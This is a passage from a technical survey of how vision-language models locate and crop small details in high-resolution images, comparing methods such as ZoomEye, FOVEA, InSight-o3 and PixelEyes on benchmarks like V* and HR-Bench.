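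ConFoThinking fixes both problems, but it requires training the model. Wu and colleagues used about 49,000 examples with marked regions to teach the model to write such a phrase and to concentrate the phrase's attention in layer 22. After training, attention peaked in that layer for 63.7% of examples. They also trained a small detector to convert the attention map into a box. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.3% on V* without cropping, 86.4% when it wrote its own coordinates for a zoom tool, and 92.1% with ConFoThinking. When the researchers took attention from everything the model had written instead of the short phrase, the score fell to 84.3%, the same as without cropping.

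### Searching a tree of sub-images

*ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also divides the image, but replaces the trained search model with questions that any vision-language model can answer. It treats the image as a tree, with the whole picture as the root and its four quarters as the branches. Each quarter divides again until a piece fits the encoder without shrinking.

In ZoomEye, the model first lists the objects it needs. For each piece of the image, it then answers whether the object is visible there and whether zooming in further might reveal it. ZoomEye scores the piece using the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", which are more informative than the word alone. The question about zooming counts for more near the root of the tree, where small objects are invisible anyway, and the question about visibility counts for more at deeper levels.

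The search always moves to the highest-scoring unopened piece, even if that piece is in another branch, so it can recover from a bad guess. At each piece, it also asks the model whether it can answer the user's question yet, and it stops when the probability of "Yes" is high enough. For a question such as how many dogs are in the picture, it doesn't stop early and keeps every piece that seems to contain a dog.

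With ZoomEye, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3% on V*, compared with 62.3% with ViCrop. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer open model, improved from 75.4% to 90.6%.

On the 8K version of HR-Bench, ZoomEye raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on questions about a single object from 67.3% to 88.5%, but lowered its score on questions that compare objects from 52.3% to 50.0%. One likely reason is that ZoomEye's final crop is the smallest rectangle around all the pieces it kept. If two objects are in opposite corners, that rectangle covers nearly the whole picture, so cropping barely enlarges them.

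ZoomEye is slow. It averaged 8.2 steps on V*, and each step down the tree adds four new pieces to score. *BVS* (2026), which proposes a rival search method, puts the usual number of rounds with the model at more than ten. Wu and colleagues timed ZoomEye at 49.8 seconds per V* question and ConFoThinking at 12.1, although the two probably ran on different base models.

The yes-or-no scores can also lead the search to the wrong place. LLaVA-OneVision answered 93.5% of V* questions correctly when ZoomEye's final box covered at least half of the target, and 54.6% when it covered less. This is partly because the fixed grid ignores object boundaries. *CVSearch* (2026) reports that deeper trees split more objects and take longer, but that three levels are too coarse for images of 16K resolution and above.

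Finding the target doesn't guarantee the right answer either. On questions about position in satellite images, ZoomEye lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 61.4% to 48.5%. Shen and colleagues describe a case where the search found the target but the model still answered wrongly, apparently because it could not relate the cropped region to the whole image.

### Asking the model for coordinates

People who use a commercial model through an online service cannot see its attention maps, but they can still ask it which region to zoom in on. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tried this with six current models on 601 questions about small details, drawn from V*, HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

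In the first call of their two-step zoom, Vohra and Xu ask the model for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the region, as fractions of the image's width and height. A program widens this box by 20% on each side, enlarges it further if it is under 512 pixels or a tenth of the photograph's longer side, and cuts it from the original file. A second call sends the crop with an overview of the photograph. For comparison, they also cut each photograph into four or nine overlapping tiles and sent them all with an overview, which avoids choosing a region.

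| Model | Whole photograph | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The two OpenAI models do badly on whole photographs mainly because the service rejects very large images by default, so they lost 215 of the 601 questions. On the accepted photographs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0%.

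The two-step zoom scored at most 2.5 points below the tiles and sometimes beat them, using about 40% as many image tokens across both calls. Its advantage over tiles was clearly larger than chance only for GPT-6 Luna.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a valid box for 87% of questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 96%, and the program sent the whole photograph for the rest. The other models always gave a valid box. Vohra and Xu don't report how often a valid box was in the wrong place. The boxes were evidently good enough to raise scores a lot, a better result than Ge and colleagues got from small open models on heavily shrunk images. Newer models, a sharper first view and the added margin probably all contributed.

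ConFoThinking offers one explanation of why a model puts its box in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues collected V* questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B drew a box that barely overlapped the target and then answered incorrectly. In the middle layers, the model attended more to the target than to the box it was about to write. In the late layers, which produce the digits, attention shifted towards the wrong box. So at least some bad boxes seem to arise while the model is writing the coordinates, after it has found the target. Because the model writes each coordinate digit by digit, one wrong digit can also move an edge a long way.

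### How large the crop should be

Each of these methods has its own rule of thumb for size. Liu and colleagues derived a general rule, which they call the coverage–resolution objective. It scores a crop by multiplying the probability that the crop contains the target by the probability that the target is legible at that size.

A crop is meant to reduce uncertainty about the answer. If a question has four equally likely options, the uncertainty is two bits, and a crop that shows which one is correct removes both.

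1. A crop shows the target only if the target is inside it and is legible there. If the two are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities.
2. If the crop doesn't show the target, it carries no information about the answer, and the uncertainty stays where it was.
3. If the crop does show the target, the reader answers with certainty, and the uncertainty drops to zero.
4. The expected reduction is therefore P(contains) × P(legible) × the starting uncertainty.
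5. The starting uncertainty is the same for every crop, so the planner can ignore it and choose the crop with the largest product.

The planner assigns a probability distribution over where the target is in the image, and the first probability is the part of that distribution that falls inside the box. The second probability depends on how many tokens the crop provides per unit of area. Liu and colleagues assume it follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero when tokens are sparse, rising steeply around some threshold and levelling off near 1.

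Suppose the planner in the railway-station example assigns a fairly high probability to the sign being near the stairs and compares three crops. The probabilities are invented.

| Crop | Contains the sign | Sign is legible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Tight | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The medium crop works best overall, although it is best on neither measure. If the planner's estimate of the sign's location became more certain, the tight crop would work better than the medium one once its chance of containing the sign passed 59%.

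The same reasoning applies when a crop turns up nothing. If the tight crop shows no sign, the chance that the sign is inside it drops from 40% to about 3%, because the crop would almost certainly have shown it. If the medium crop shows no sign, the chance drops only from 80% to about 55%, so the sign is still more likely than not to be inside, too blurred to make out. In that case, a planner should take a sharper look at the same area before moving on.

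Liu and colleagues tested whether a model updates its probabilities in this way. They showed it a sharp crop of an irrelevant region from each of 150 satellite images. The probability it assigned to that region fell almost to zero, and the difference shifted to the rest of the image.

### Why a wide look and a tight look need each other

The product has a weakness when the planner can take several looks. If the planner has no information about where the sign is, a wide look still scores only 0.10. A tight crop placed at random might cover a fiftieth of the plausible area, so it would score only 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.02.

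A wide look followed by a tight crop can nearly settle the question. The wide look reveals a blue smudge by the stairs, which doesn't answer the question but might raise the chance that a tight crop contains the sign from 2% to 90%. The tight crop then has a value of 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this pattern the information cliff, because a single look has almost no value until both conditions hold, and then its value jumps.

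The formula misses this because it counts only information about the answer, and finding the sign doesn't reveal the number on it. A planner that always takes the crop with the highest immediate value will therefore undervalue the wide look. It has to plan at least one step ahead, taking into account what each crop would allow it to do next.

The model also has to retain what it learned from the first look. On 50 questions about satellite images, Liu and colleagues gave a model the same sequence of crops with and without the reasoning it had written between them. It answered 66% correctly with that reasoning and 48% without it.

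### Refining a proposed crop

Liu and colleagues turned the objective into a procedure called FOVEA, which needs no training. It steps in whenever a model requests a crop.

1. The model proposes a box.
2. A program makes two more boxes from it, one at 0.8 times its size and one at 1.5 times.
3. For each of the three crops, the model says three times whether the crop contains enough to answer the question.
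4. The program returns the crop with the largest share of yes answers.

FOVEA uses the share of yes answers in place of the product of the two probabilities, without calculating either one. The reasoning is that a model should answer no both when the target is missing and when it is illegible. With three answers, only four scores are possible, so candidates are likely to tie.

With Qwen3-VL-30B, FOVEA averaged 77.7% over five sets of questions, compared with 75.1% when the program used its proposed crops unchanged and 73.3% when the model answered directly. Refining the crops added 3.5 to 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, the 4K version of HR-Bench and CV-Bench, which includes questions about depth and spatial relations. It added 1.5 points, or three questions, on V*. An 8B model showed the same pattern, averaging 74.9% with FOVEA, 72.5% with unrefined crops and 70.9% with direct answering.

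Satellite images are harder because the targets are sparse and often nearly invisible in the first view. Liu and colleagues used 150 questions about such images to compare the basic procedure with two versions that need more computation. One shifts the box at random up to six times and mostly keeps changes that don't lower the score. The other simulates each candidate crop, asks the model which crop it would request next, and scores the candidate by how useful that next crop would be.

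| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own crops, unrefined | 45.1% | 46,500 | 300 |
| FOVEA, basic | 47.6% | 301,900 | 3,100 |
| FOVEA, random shifts | 51.4% | 359,300 | 4,000 |
| FOVEA, look-ahead | 54.7% | 441,400 | 17,500 |
| Oracle crop | 68.0% | not reported | not reported |

Looking ahead gained 9.6 points, or about 14 more correct answers, which fits the argument that choosing step by step undervalues wide views. It used 9.5 times as many input tokens and 55 times as many output tokens. The basic version gained less relative to its input here, using 6.5 times as many input tokens for about four more correct answers. It may be worth using on ordinary photographs, where the first proposal is usually closer to the target. No version helps when none of the candidate crops contains the target.

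### Which assumptions are doubtful

The product depends on assumptions that Liu and colleagues state explicitly. The least realistic is that a reader who can see the target will answer correctly. Even with oracle crops, the model got 32% of the satellite questions wrong. In one case the crop clearly showed four orange structures and the model counted three. Such errors wouldn't affect the choice of crop if they were equally common on every crop, because the ranking would stay the same. But a tight crop can remove surroundings that the reader needs, and the formula doesn't penalize this.

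The derivation also assumes that a model can tell whether it has seen the target. In a check on 50 satellite questions, the model labeled oracle crops sufficient 63% of the time and irrelevant or random crops sufficient 19% of the time, so its judgments are useful but quite noisy.

Confidence may be a weaker signal in some commercial models. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered wrongly from the whole photograph but correctly from tiles. The two Gemini models were highly confident in their wrong answers in 43% and 48% of these cases, and the two Claude models in 5% and 9%. A method that relies on the model's own judgement of a crop might therefore work better with Claude, although nobody has run FOVEA on both model families.

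Another assumption is that the target's location is unrelated to the answer. This is reasonable when the question is about the colour of a car, but not when the question is which quarter of a satellite image contains the stadium. There the location is the answer, so an empty crop rules out part of the image. Liu and colleagues ran several of their checks on position questions like this.

Two simplifications in the formula affect the choice of size. It treats the target as a point, so an object that the crop cuts in half can count as fully covered. It also makes legibility depend on the area of the crop and not on the size of the target, although a bus is still recognisable in a crop where a number plate is a blur. FOVEA avoids some of these problems because its yes-or-no question is about the actual crop and target.

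Another experiment supports that design. Liu and colleagues divided each of 50 satellite images into nine equal cells and had the model choose one, either by judging each cell separately or by comparing all nine at once. The centre of the chosen cell fell inside the target region 52% of the time when the model judged cells separately, 34% when it compared them together, and 12% when the choice was random. Nine images viewed together have to share the model's capacity, so the joint comparison recreates the original problem.

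### Margins, overviews and sharpened crops

The crop should nearly always be larger than the box the planner proposes. A sensible default is Vohra and Xu's rule, which adds 20% on each side and never goes below 512 pixels or a tenth of the longer side. They didn't test other margins, so 20% isn't necessarily the best one. FOVEA's larger candidate is similar, since 1.5 times the size adds 25% on each side.

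In the station example, a 20% margin would have added 80 pixels to each side of the 400-pixel box, probably enough to include the rest of the sign and make the second crop unnecessary. The wider crop covers almost twice the area, so at the same rendered size the sign would fill about 8 tokens instead of 16, still nearly ten times as many as in the first pass. Rendering the crop at 627 pixels instead of 448 restores the full 16 tokens but uses about 250 more tokens in total, and small objects benefit from much greater enlargement than that.

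A question about two objects needs either one box around both or a separate crop of each with its position stated. Separate crops are better if a single box would cover most of the image.

ViCrop, ConFoThinking and the two-step zoom all send the whole image along with the crop to show where the crop belongs. ZoomEye also draws a red rectangle on the whole image to mark the crop when the base model can take both views. The whole image doesn't have to be sharp, and there is some reason to keep it small. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) found that models trained to crop tended to answer from the full image and largely ignore the crop when the full image was allowed up to 16,384 tokens. This is probably because in training the crop came from an image of the same resolution and added no new pixels.

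Sending both the full image and the crop doesn't prevent every mistake. In an example from LookWise, a model correctly answered "speeding" when asked what a street scene prohibited. After it also received a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", it changed its answer to "slow down".

Unlike plain enlargement, AI upscaling adds detail based on patterns learned from other pictures. It may turn a smudged 8 into a crisp 3, and the reader then can't tell that the digit was unclear. None of the papers on the methods described here reports a test of such upscalers, so the case against them rests more on this reasoning than on measurements. Plain enlargement can also reduce accuracy. Vohra and Xu cite work by Schild and de Melo in which some open models became less accurate when an image was upscaled without changing its content.

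## Splitting the planner from the region finder

ConFoThinking found that a model can attend to the right object and still output box coordinates that miss it. One remedy is to have the model act only as a planner, which describes what it needs to see instead of giving exact coordinates. A separate model or tool, the region finder, then locates it.

### Programs that call vision tools

This division of labour is older than the crop loop. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes a short program to answer a question about a picture it never sees. GPT-3 works from a few sample questions paired with hand-written programs. Each line it writes calls one of 20 modules, including an object detector, a cropping function and a small question-answering model.

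One sample question asks whether a small truck is to the left or the right of the people wearing helmets. The program locates the people, crops the area to one side of them, asks the question-answering model whether that crop contains a small truck, and turns the reply into "left" or "right". On GQA, a benchmark of questions that take several such steps, VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than a question-answering model alone. A person can inspect the result of every step. *Visual Programming*, a slide deck of examples from the Allen Institute for AI, attributes most failures to faulty logic in the program or a wrong prediction by one module.

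*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a code-writing model, to generate ordinary Python. Codex reads a description of the available functions but not the code behind them. When asked how many muffins each child can have for the split to be fair, Codex writes a program that finds eight muffins and two children in the image and divides eight by two.

On RefCOCO, where the task is to locate the object a phrase describes, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, while GLIP, the detector it uses to find objects, scored 55.0% by itself. The gain on GQA was smaller. ViperGPT scored 48.1%, and BLIP-2, the model it uses for simple questions, scored 44.7%. Models trained specifically for these tasks scored much higher, up to 94.0% on RefCOCO and 72.1% on GQA.

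In both systems, the language model writes the entire program before any tool processes the image. ViperGPT's Python can branch on what a tool returns, but if the detector misses the truck, the language model does not revise the program. Newer systems let the planner examine each result before it makes the next request.

### A planner that asks for regions in words

InSight-o3, the system Li and colleagues used for the resolution comparison above, has two agents. The planner is a strong general model, GPT-5-mini in the main experiments, and the searcher is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

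1. The planner reads the question, works out which visual facts are missing and writes a description of one region.
2. The searcher receives the image and the description. It can crop a candidate region to check it, and it then outputs a bounding box, or four zeros if it can't find the target.
3. A program cuts the box from the original file and returns it to the planner as an image.
4. The planner answers or asks for another region, up to six times. If the searcher found nothing, a message suggests rewording the request, for example by naming a larger and clearly visible area.

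The search model in Wu and Xie's 2023 system took the name of an object as input. InSight-o3's searcher takes a description in ordinary language, so the planner can ask for the area to the left of a wooden chair, or for the chart showing a company's revenue over the last decade. The planner's instructions rule out requests such as "the third largest bar", probably because the searcher would have to read the chart before it could find the region.

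### Training the searcher

Training both agents together is difficult because it is unclear which one caused a wrong answer, and each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore kept the planner fixed and trained only the searcher, using reinforcement learning on two kinds of task.

For one kind, the correct box is known in advance. Layout-detection software marked about 10,000 regions in infographics, and a small model described each one. It was told to write as if it couldn't see the region clearly, so its descriptions resemble those of a planner working from a coarse first pass. The searcher's reward depends on intersection over union, the area its box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. The reward is 0 for an overlap of 0.25 or less, then rises linearly to 1 for a perfect match, so an overlap of 0.7 earns 0.6. This overlap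 reward counts for 80% of the total and correct formatting for 20%, and the searcher gets neither unless it has used the cropping tool at least once.

The other kind of task uses requests that the planner writes while trying to answer a question. The planner rates each returned crop as helpful or unhelpful. Because these ratings are sometimes wrong, the searcher gets the main reward only if the planner rated the crop helpful and answered correctly.

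These questions have to be too hard for the planner alone, or the searcher would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues stitched many pictures into large collages in which the target fills less than one five-thousandth of the area. They then dropped every question that the planner could answer without searching in at least one of three attempts, leaving about 15,000.

Removing the planner's rating from the reward lowered average accuracy over V*, the hard VisualProbe questions and O3-Bench from 63.2% to 60.6%. Removing the requirement that the answer be correct instead lowered it to 62.2%. But most of the gain came from training that didn't involve the planner. With GPT-5-mini as the planner at test time, O3-Bench accuracy was 47.5% with the untrained searcher, 58.8% after training on box overlap alone and 61.5% after both kinds of training. With the smaller GPT-5-nano as the planner, a training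 step took 130 seconds on overlap alone and 693 seconds on both. A developer who has images with marked regions could reasonably train on overlap alone.

### What the searcher adds, and when it does harm

With the trained searcher, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on O3-Bench rose from 39.0% to 61.5%. The table from Li and colleagues gives the percentage of correct answers for other planners, all using the searcher trained alongside GPT-5-mini.

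| Planner | Benchmark | Planner alone | With untrained searcher | With trained searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | O3-Bench | 39.0 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | VisualProbe, hard | 26.4 | 37.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | O3-Bench | 28.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | VisualProbe, hard | 26.4 | 15.4 | 25.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | O3-Bench | 60.4 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | VisualProbe, hard | 39.6 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
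| Qwen3-VL-32B | O3-Bench | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VisualProbe, hard | 28.6 | 21.7 | 36.8 |

GPT-5-mini's gain is probably a little inflated, because O3-Bench leaves out questions that GPT-5-mini and two other models all solved, which lowers GPT-5-mini's starting score. The gain does not depend on the searcher's higher image resolution. GPT-5-mini receives images of about 1.6 megapixels, while the searcher can take 12.8. When Li and colleagues limited the searcher to 1.6 megapixels, the O3-Bench score was still 60.5%.

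An untrained searcher often lowered accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 26.4% to 15.4% on the hard VisualProbe questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash lost accuracy on five of six benchmarks, and Qwen3-VL-32B lost 17 points on V*. In the examples Li and colleagues examined, the searcher often returned the wrong region or reported that the target was absent. After several failures, the planner stopped using it and answered from its own view of the image.

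Li and colleagues attribute the losses to some planners' weakness at using tools over several turns. That may be true of GPT-4o, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B both beat GPT-5-mini on O3-Bench without help, and they lost more from the bad searcher. A planner that already sees well has more correct answers to lose when a crop is bad. The untrained searcher was also at a disadvantage because it could not follow the full instructions. It got a simpler prompt without the cropping tool and never checked its boxes, while the trained searcher did, usually with a single crop. Anyone building such a system should test the region finder on marked regions before connecting it to a planner.

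O3-Bench marks the regions that each question needs, which makes it possible to test a planner with oracle crops. Given those crops along with the full image, GPT-5-mini scored 67.5%. The trained searcher achieved 22.5 of the 28.5 points that oracle crops added. Finding the region was not the problem in the remaining third of the questions, which GPT-5-mini got wrong even with the oracle crops. Li and colleagues judged that the planner caused most of InSight-o3's wrong answers on O3-Bench, for instance by relying on general knowledge over what the crop showed. A better finder also does little for a weak planner, since the same oracle crops raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score only from 27.4% to 35.4%.

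### A segmentation tool as the finder

The region finder need not be a language model. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses SAMTok, a segmentation model that marks the exact pixels of the object a phrase describes. The planner is a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

1. The planner writes a short note on which area of the picture is worth examining, a rough box around that area and a phrase for the target, such as "the woman wearing a black mask".
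2. A program cuts out the rough box and passes it to SAMTok with the phrase.
3. If SAMTok returns an outline, the program draws the tightest box around it, widens that box by a fixed proportion and returns the crop from the original file.
4. If SAMTok finds nothing, the program returns the rough crop unchanged, and the planner chooses a new area that overlaps little with the earlier ones.

All boxes refer to the original image, so the planner never has to convert coordinates from a crop within a crop. After a miss, the planner moves to a new area, which is a breadth-first search, whereas models that choose their own crops often go deeper into the same area. Gong and colleagues argue that such a model can't be expected to notice it is in the wrong place, because noticing would require the same perception that failed to find the target. When SAMTok misses, the planner has a reason to look elsewhere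 that doesn't depend on its own perception.

One test question is about the colour of an umbrella in a photograph of a dense city. SAMTok first outlined a white disc on a roof. The planner identified the disc as a satellite dish, then chose the lower left of the photograph and got back a crop of the correct umbrella, which was black and white.

An outline suits a helmet or an umbrella, but not a block of numbers in a table or a stretch of a map. For charts, maps and dense text, the planner can request a plain box, which the program crops without calling SAMTok.

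To train the planner, Gong and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the same tools and about 7,000 questions, and kept the 5,800 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. They then trained Qwen3-VL on these trajectories, followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested Gemini-3-Flash itself with the tools, without any training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | PixelEyes, 8B | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash with the tools |
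|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 86.4 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| HR-Bench (4K) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| HR-Bench (8K) | 74.6 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| VisualProbe, hard | 51.9 | 59.4 | 47.2 | 61.3 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 49.0 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 63.4 |
| TreeBench | 46.9 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

The gains are large when the difficulty is finding something small. They are slight on TreeBench for the small model, and Gemini answered about five fewer of the 800 questions correctly on the 4K version of HR-Bench.

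### Which parts of PixelEyes matter

Gong and colleagues compared search orders in variants of the 4B version, before any reinforcement learning, on Pinpoint-Bench, their own set of questions about very small targets. The rule about moving to a new area helped when the planner used outlines, and that combination scored 52.7%. Every version that used plain boxes scored lower, and among those it hardly mattered whether the planner searched broadly, deeply or without a rule. Their explanation is that a planner relying on its own perception can't confidently rule out an area it has already seen.

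However, search order probably matters on a minority of questions, because the fully trained 4B version made only about one crop per question on average. It averaged 2.09 turns, and the last turn is the answer.

With Sa2VA in place of SAMTok as the segmentation tool, the system answered fewer questions correctly and found the target less often. Sa2VA frequently returned no outline for tiny objects in large images, which left the planner with the rough crop. SAMTok's calls succeeded 476 times out of 480. If success here means that an outline came back, SAMTok almost never signaled that an area was empty. The planner had to detect on its own when the outline was around the wrong thing, as it did with the satellite dish.

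The plain-box option added 1.75 points (14 questions) on the 4K version of HR-Bench and 0.38 points (three questions) on the 8K version. Without it, the system already beat the unmodified model by 1.75 points on 4K and 6.6 points on 8K.

Tight crops can also make it harder to judge how objects are placed relative to each other, because a close-up of one object leaves out the other. On the 50 Pinpoint-Bench questions of this kind, the 4B version answered 23 correctly, while the unmodified Qwen3-VL-4B answered 30, though 50 questions are too few to measure the loss precisely. On the 253 questions about an object's attributes, the 4B version answered 143 correctly and the unmodified model answered 111.

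### What passes between the parts

The planner's request to the finder can leave out necessary detail. In a test of camera-controlling systems described below, weaker planners sometimes sent "car" when they needed to send "car to the right". PixelEyes reduces this risk by sending a rough box along with the phrase. Pixel-Searcher, the system in *From Web to Pixels* (2026), handles questions that identify an object only indirectly, so its planner must first search the web to work out what the object is. The planner then sends the finder the object's name, its visual category and a list of cues to check against the picture, but not the rest of the search.

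The planner can receive an image or only text in reply. InSight-o3 and PixelEyes both return pixels, so the planner also has to read the image. In *SCOPE*, Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra (2026) use text in a system that controls a camera's direction and zoom. A user might ask the camera to turn right in steps until at least six traffic cones are visible. The planner is a language model that calls vision models as tools and receives a count, a transcribed sign or a short answer.

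They give two main reasons for splitting the planner from the region finder. First, each image would add between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens to the planner's context, and the total would grow with every turn. Second, it was hard to find small open models that could see well, call tools reliably and run fast enough for a live camera.

Hindsbo and colleagues tested 19 pairings of planner and vision model on 536 tasks in simulated city scenes. The best pairing completed 73.8% of the tasks, and the average was 66.2%. A language model sorted the failures by cause and attributed 46.7% of them to the vision model misreading or miscounting. Counting those cases as successes would raise the average to 82.0%. When the vision model replies only in text, the planner can't check what it reports. A text-only tool that outlined the satellite dish when asked about the umbrella's colour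 might have returned only "white".

The experiment also tests the claim that a split system is easy to upgrade. Replacing Moondream2 with the newer Moondream3 was easy but did not clearly improve the system. With the largest planner, accuracy on reading text rose from 55.6% to 83.3%, but accuracy on describing objects fell from 48.3% to 34.8%, and the average over all categories fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. No planner in the study received images, so the study can't show how much accuracy is lost with text-only replies.

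Returning pixels doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. *CVSearch* includes a case in which the finder located a silver car precisely, but the answering model called it blue. In another, the system found the clock in question and described its white face, but the expected answer was green, for the frame.

### One model or two

A single model that both plans and finds regions needs no second model in memory, and it loses no information by having to describe the target region in words to another model. It can also keep looking and reasoning separate internally. *GazeVLM* (2026) trains a 4B model on examples that alternate between looking steps and thinking steps. The instructions for producing these examples allow only observations in looking steps and place all comparison and arithmetic in thinking steps.

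The split can also use many tokens. On O3-Bench's chart questions, InSight-o3's planner made about 3.1 requests per question. The searcher can receive up to 16,000 image tokens per request, so one question could take about 50,000 if the software doesn't store the image between requests. Limiting the searcher to 3.2 megapixels cuts the tokens to a quarter and did not lower the O3-Bench score.

Some results also favour using one model for both jobs. Mini-o3, a 7B model that chooses its own crops, scored 48.0% on the hard VisualProbe questions, according to figures Li and colleagues collected, while the best planner with InSight-o3's searcher scored 41.2%. Mini-o3's makers also made VisualProbe, so the test may suit their training. On O3-Bench, which demands more reasoning, Mini-o3 scored 29.1%, against 61.5% for a planner with InSight-o3's searcher.

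Better general models may also narrow the advantage of a split. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68.6% of O3-Bench correctly without a searcher, almost as many as Gemini-2.5-Flash with one. The trained searcher added less than a point to Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the same benchmark. The evidence that newer models still benefit from a split comes from Gong and colleagues, whose tools raised Gemini-3-Flash's scores on five of the six benchmarks in the table above. But the baseline was apparently Gemini-3-Flash without any cropping tool, so the comparison measures the combined value of cropping and SAMTok. Vohra and Xu's two-step zoom had already helped newer Gemini models without a separate finder.

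Scores from the two main studies can't be compared directly, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31.6% on the hard VisualProbe questions in Li and colleagues' comparison and 51.9% in Gong and colleagues'. That gap is larger than most of the gains either study reports.

The fairest evidence comes from comparisons that start from the same small model. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on the hard VisualProbe questions fell from 34.9% to 24.5% after training on Mini-o3's trajectories, in which the model draws its own boxes. It rose to 50.9% after training on PixelEyes' trajectories, which came from the same pool of questions. The two sets of trajectories differ in search order as well as in whether a specialist tool locates the regions, and the Pinpoint-Bench ablation only partly separates these effects. Outlines beat plain boxes in that ablation, but Gong and colleagues tested outlines only with the new-area rule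 and with no rule, because they considered depth-first search inapplicable to outlines. Using a specialist tool to locate regions does seem to help models of this size. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on the strongest planners, comparing the same model's performance with its own boxes and with a segmentation tool.

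## One model that chooses its own crops

Without a separate region finder, the answering model has to choose every box itself. It needs an interface for requesting crops partway through its answer, and training on when and where to crop.

### Tool calls and code

The model's request for a crop can be a tool call or a short program.

For tool calls, the developer sends the model a description of the tool together with the question. A minimal description of a zoom tool looks like this:

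```json
{
  "name": "zoom",
  "description": "Cut a rectangle out of an image and return it enlarged.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "source": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Image to cut from: 1 is the user's picture, 2 the first crop, and so on."
      },
      "box": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": {"type": "number"},
        "description": "Left, top, right and bottom edges, as fractions of width and height."
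      }
    },
    "required": ["source", "box"]
  }
}
```

To get the first crop in the railway-station example, the model would write one line:

```json
{"name": "zoom", "arguments": {"source": 1, "box": [0.675, 0.2, 0.775, 0.333]}}
```

The instructions in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) require the model to put such a line in its own marked section so that a program can easily find it. The program multiplies the fractions by the width and height of the original image, then crops it. Fractions avoid the conversion error described earlier because they refer to the same place in the shrunken image and the original.

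The "source" field lets the model return to an earlier image. Mini-o3, the 7B model mentioned above, can cut from the original picture or from any earlier crop, and *Neos* (2026), a system that combines web search with cropping, numbers its images for the same purpose. In the station example, the first crop sliced through the sign, and the second box ran past that crop's right edge. A model that could cut only from its latest crop could not have made the second crop. However, the same four fractions refer to a different place in each image. Gong and colleagues argue that using several coordinate systems at once overwhelms a model's spatial reasoning, so PixelEyes measures every box on the original.

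Some tools take several boxes in one request. In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026), the model finishes its search in three turns by making many crops at once. It zooms in on five possible Waldos together, or splits a crowd into a three-by-three grid and counts the people without counting anyone on a border twice. This saves turns, but the model must choose all the boxes before seeing any of the crops.

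A loop like this also needs a limit, which Neos sets at 50 turns. On the last turn, the software disables the tools and prompts the model to answer from the evidence it already has.

The alternative to a tool call is code. The same crop takes four lines of Python:

```python
from PIL import Image
photo = Image.open(image_path)
sign = photo.crop((2700, 600, 3100, 1000)).resize((448, 448))
sign.save("sign.png")
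```

Code can also rotate a sideways page, raise the contrast of a faint receipt or do arithmetic on the numbers it finds. *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open model that works this way. Small models often write code with wrong indentation or boxes that run off the picture, so Thyme's sandbox (the sealed environment that runs the code) fixes the formatting and trims the boxes to the picture's edges. It also keeps variables from earlier rounds, blocks code that would delete or rename files, and stops any program that runs longer than ten seconds.

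### Two scores for OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 crops images by writing code. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 95.7% on V* and called the benchmark largely solved. Li and colleagues measured 76.4% when they compared o3 with InSight-o3, a difference of about 37 of the 191 questions. Their score for o3 is less than a point above the 75.5% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored without cropping.

The most likely reason is that o3 had its cropping tool in one test but not the other. In the API, which developers use to access the models, o3 cropped with a tool called Code Interpreter, and OpenAI's documentation shows developers adding that tool to each request. Li and colleagues used the API's default settings apart from image detail, and a default request includes no tools. Without the tool, o3 would have had to answer from a picture shrunk to about 1280 by 1280 pixels. OpenAI also ran its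 own tests at high reasoning effort, so o3 probably thought for longer there.

A missing tool could account for most of the gap. Li and colleagues' trained searcher raised GPT-5-mini's score on V* by 13 points, from 73.8% to 86.9%. The other six or so points may come from reasoning effort, prompts or scoring. Running o3 with and without the tool at the same effort would show how much of the gap comes from the tool, but OpenAI is retiring o3 from the API.

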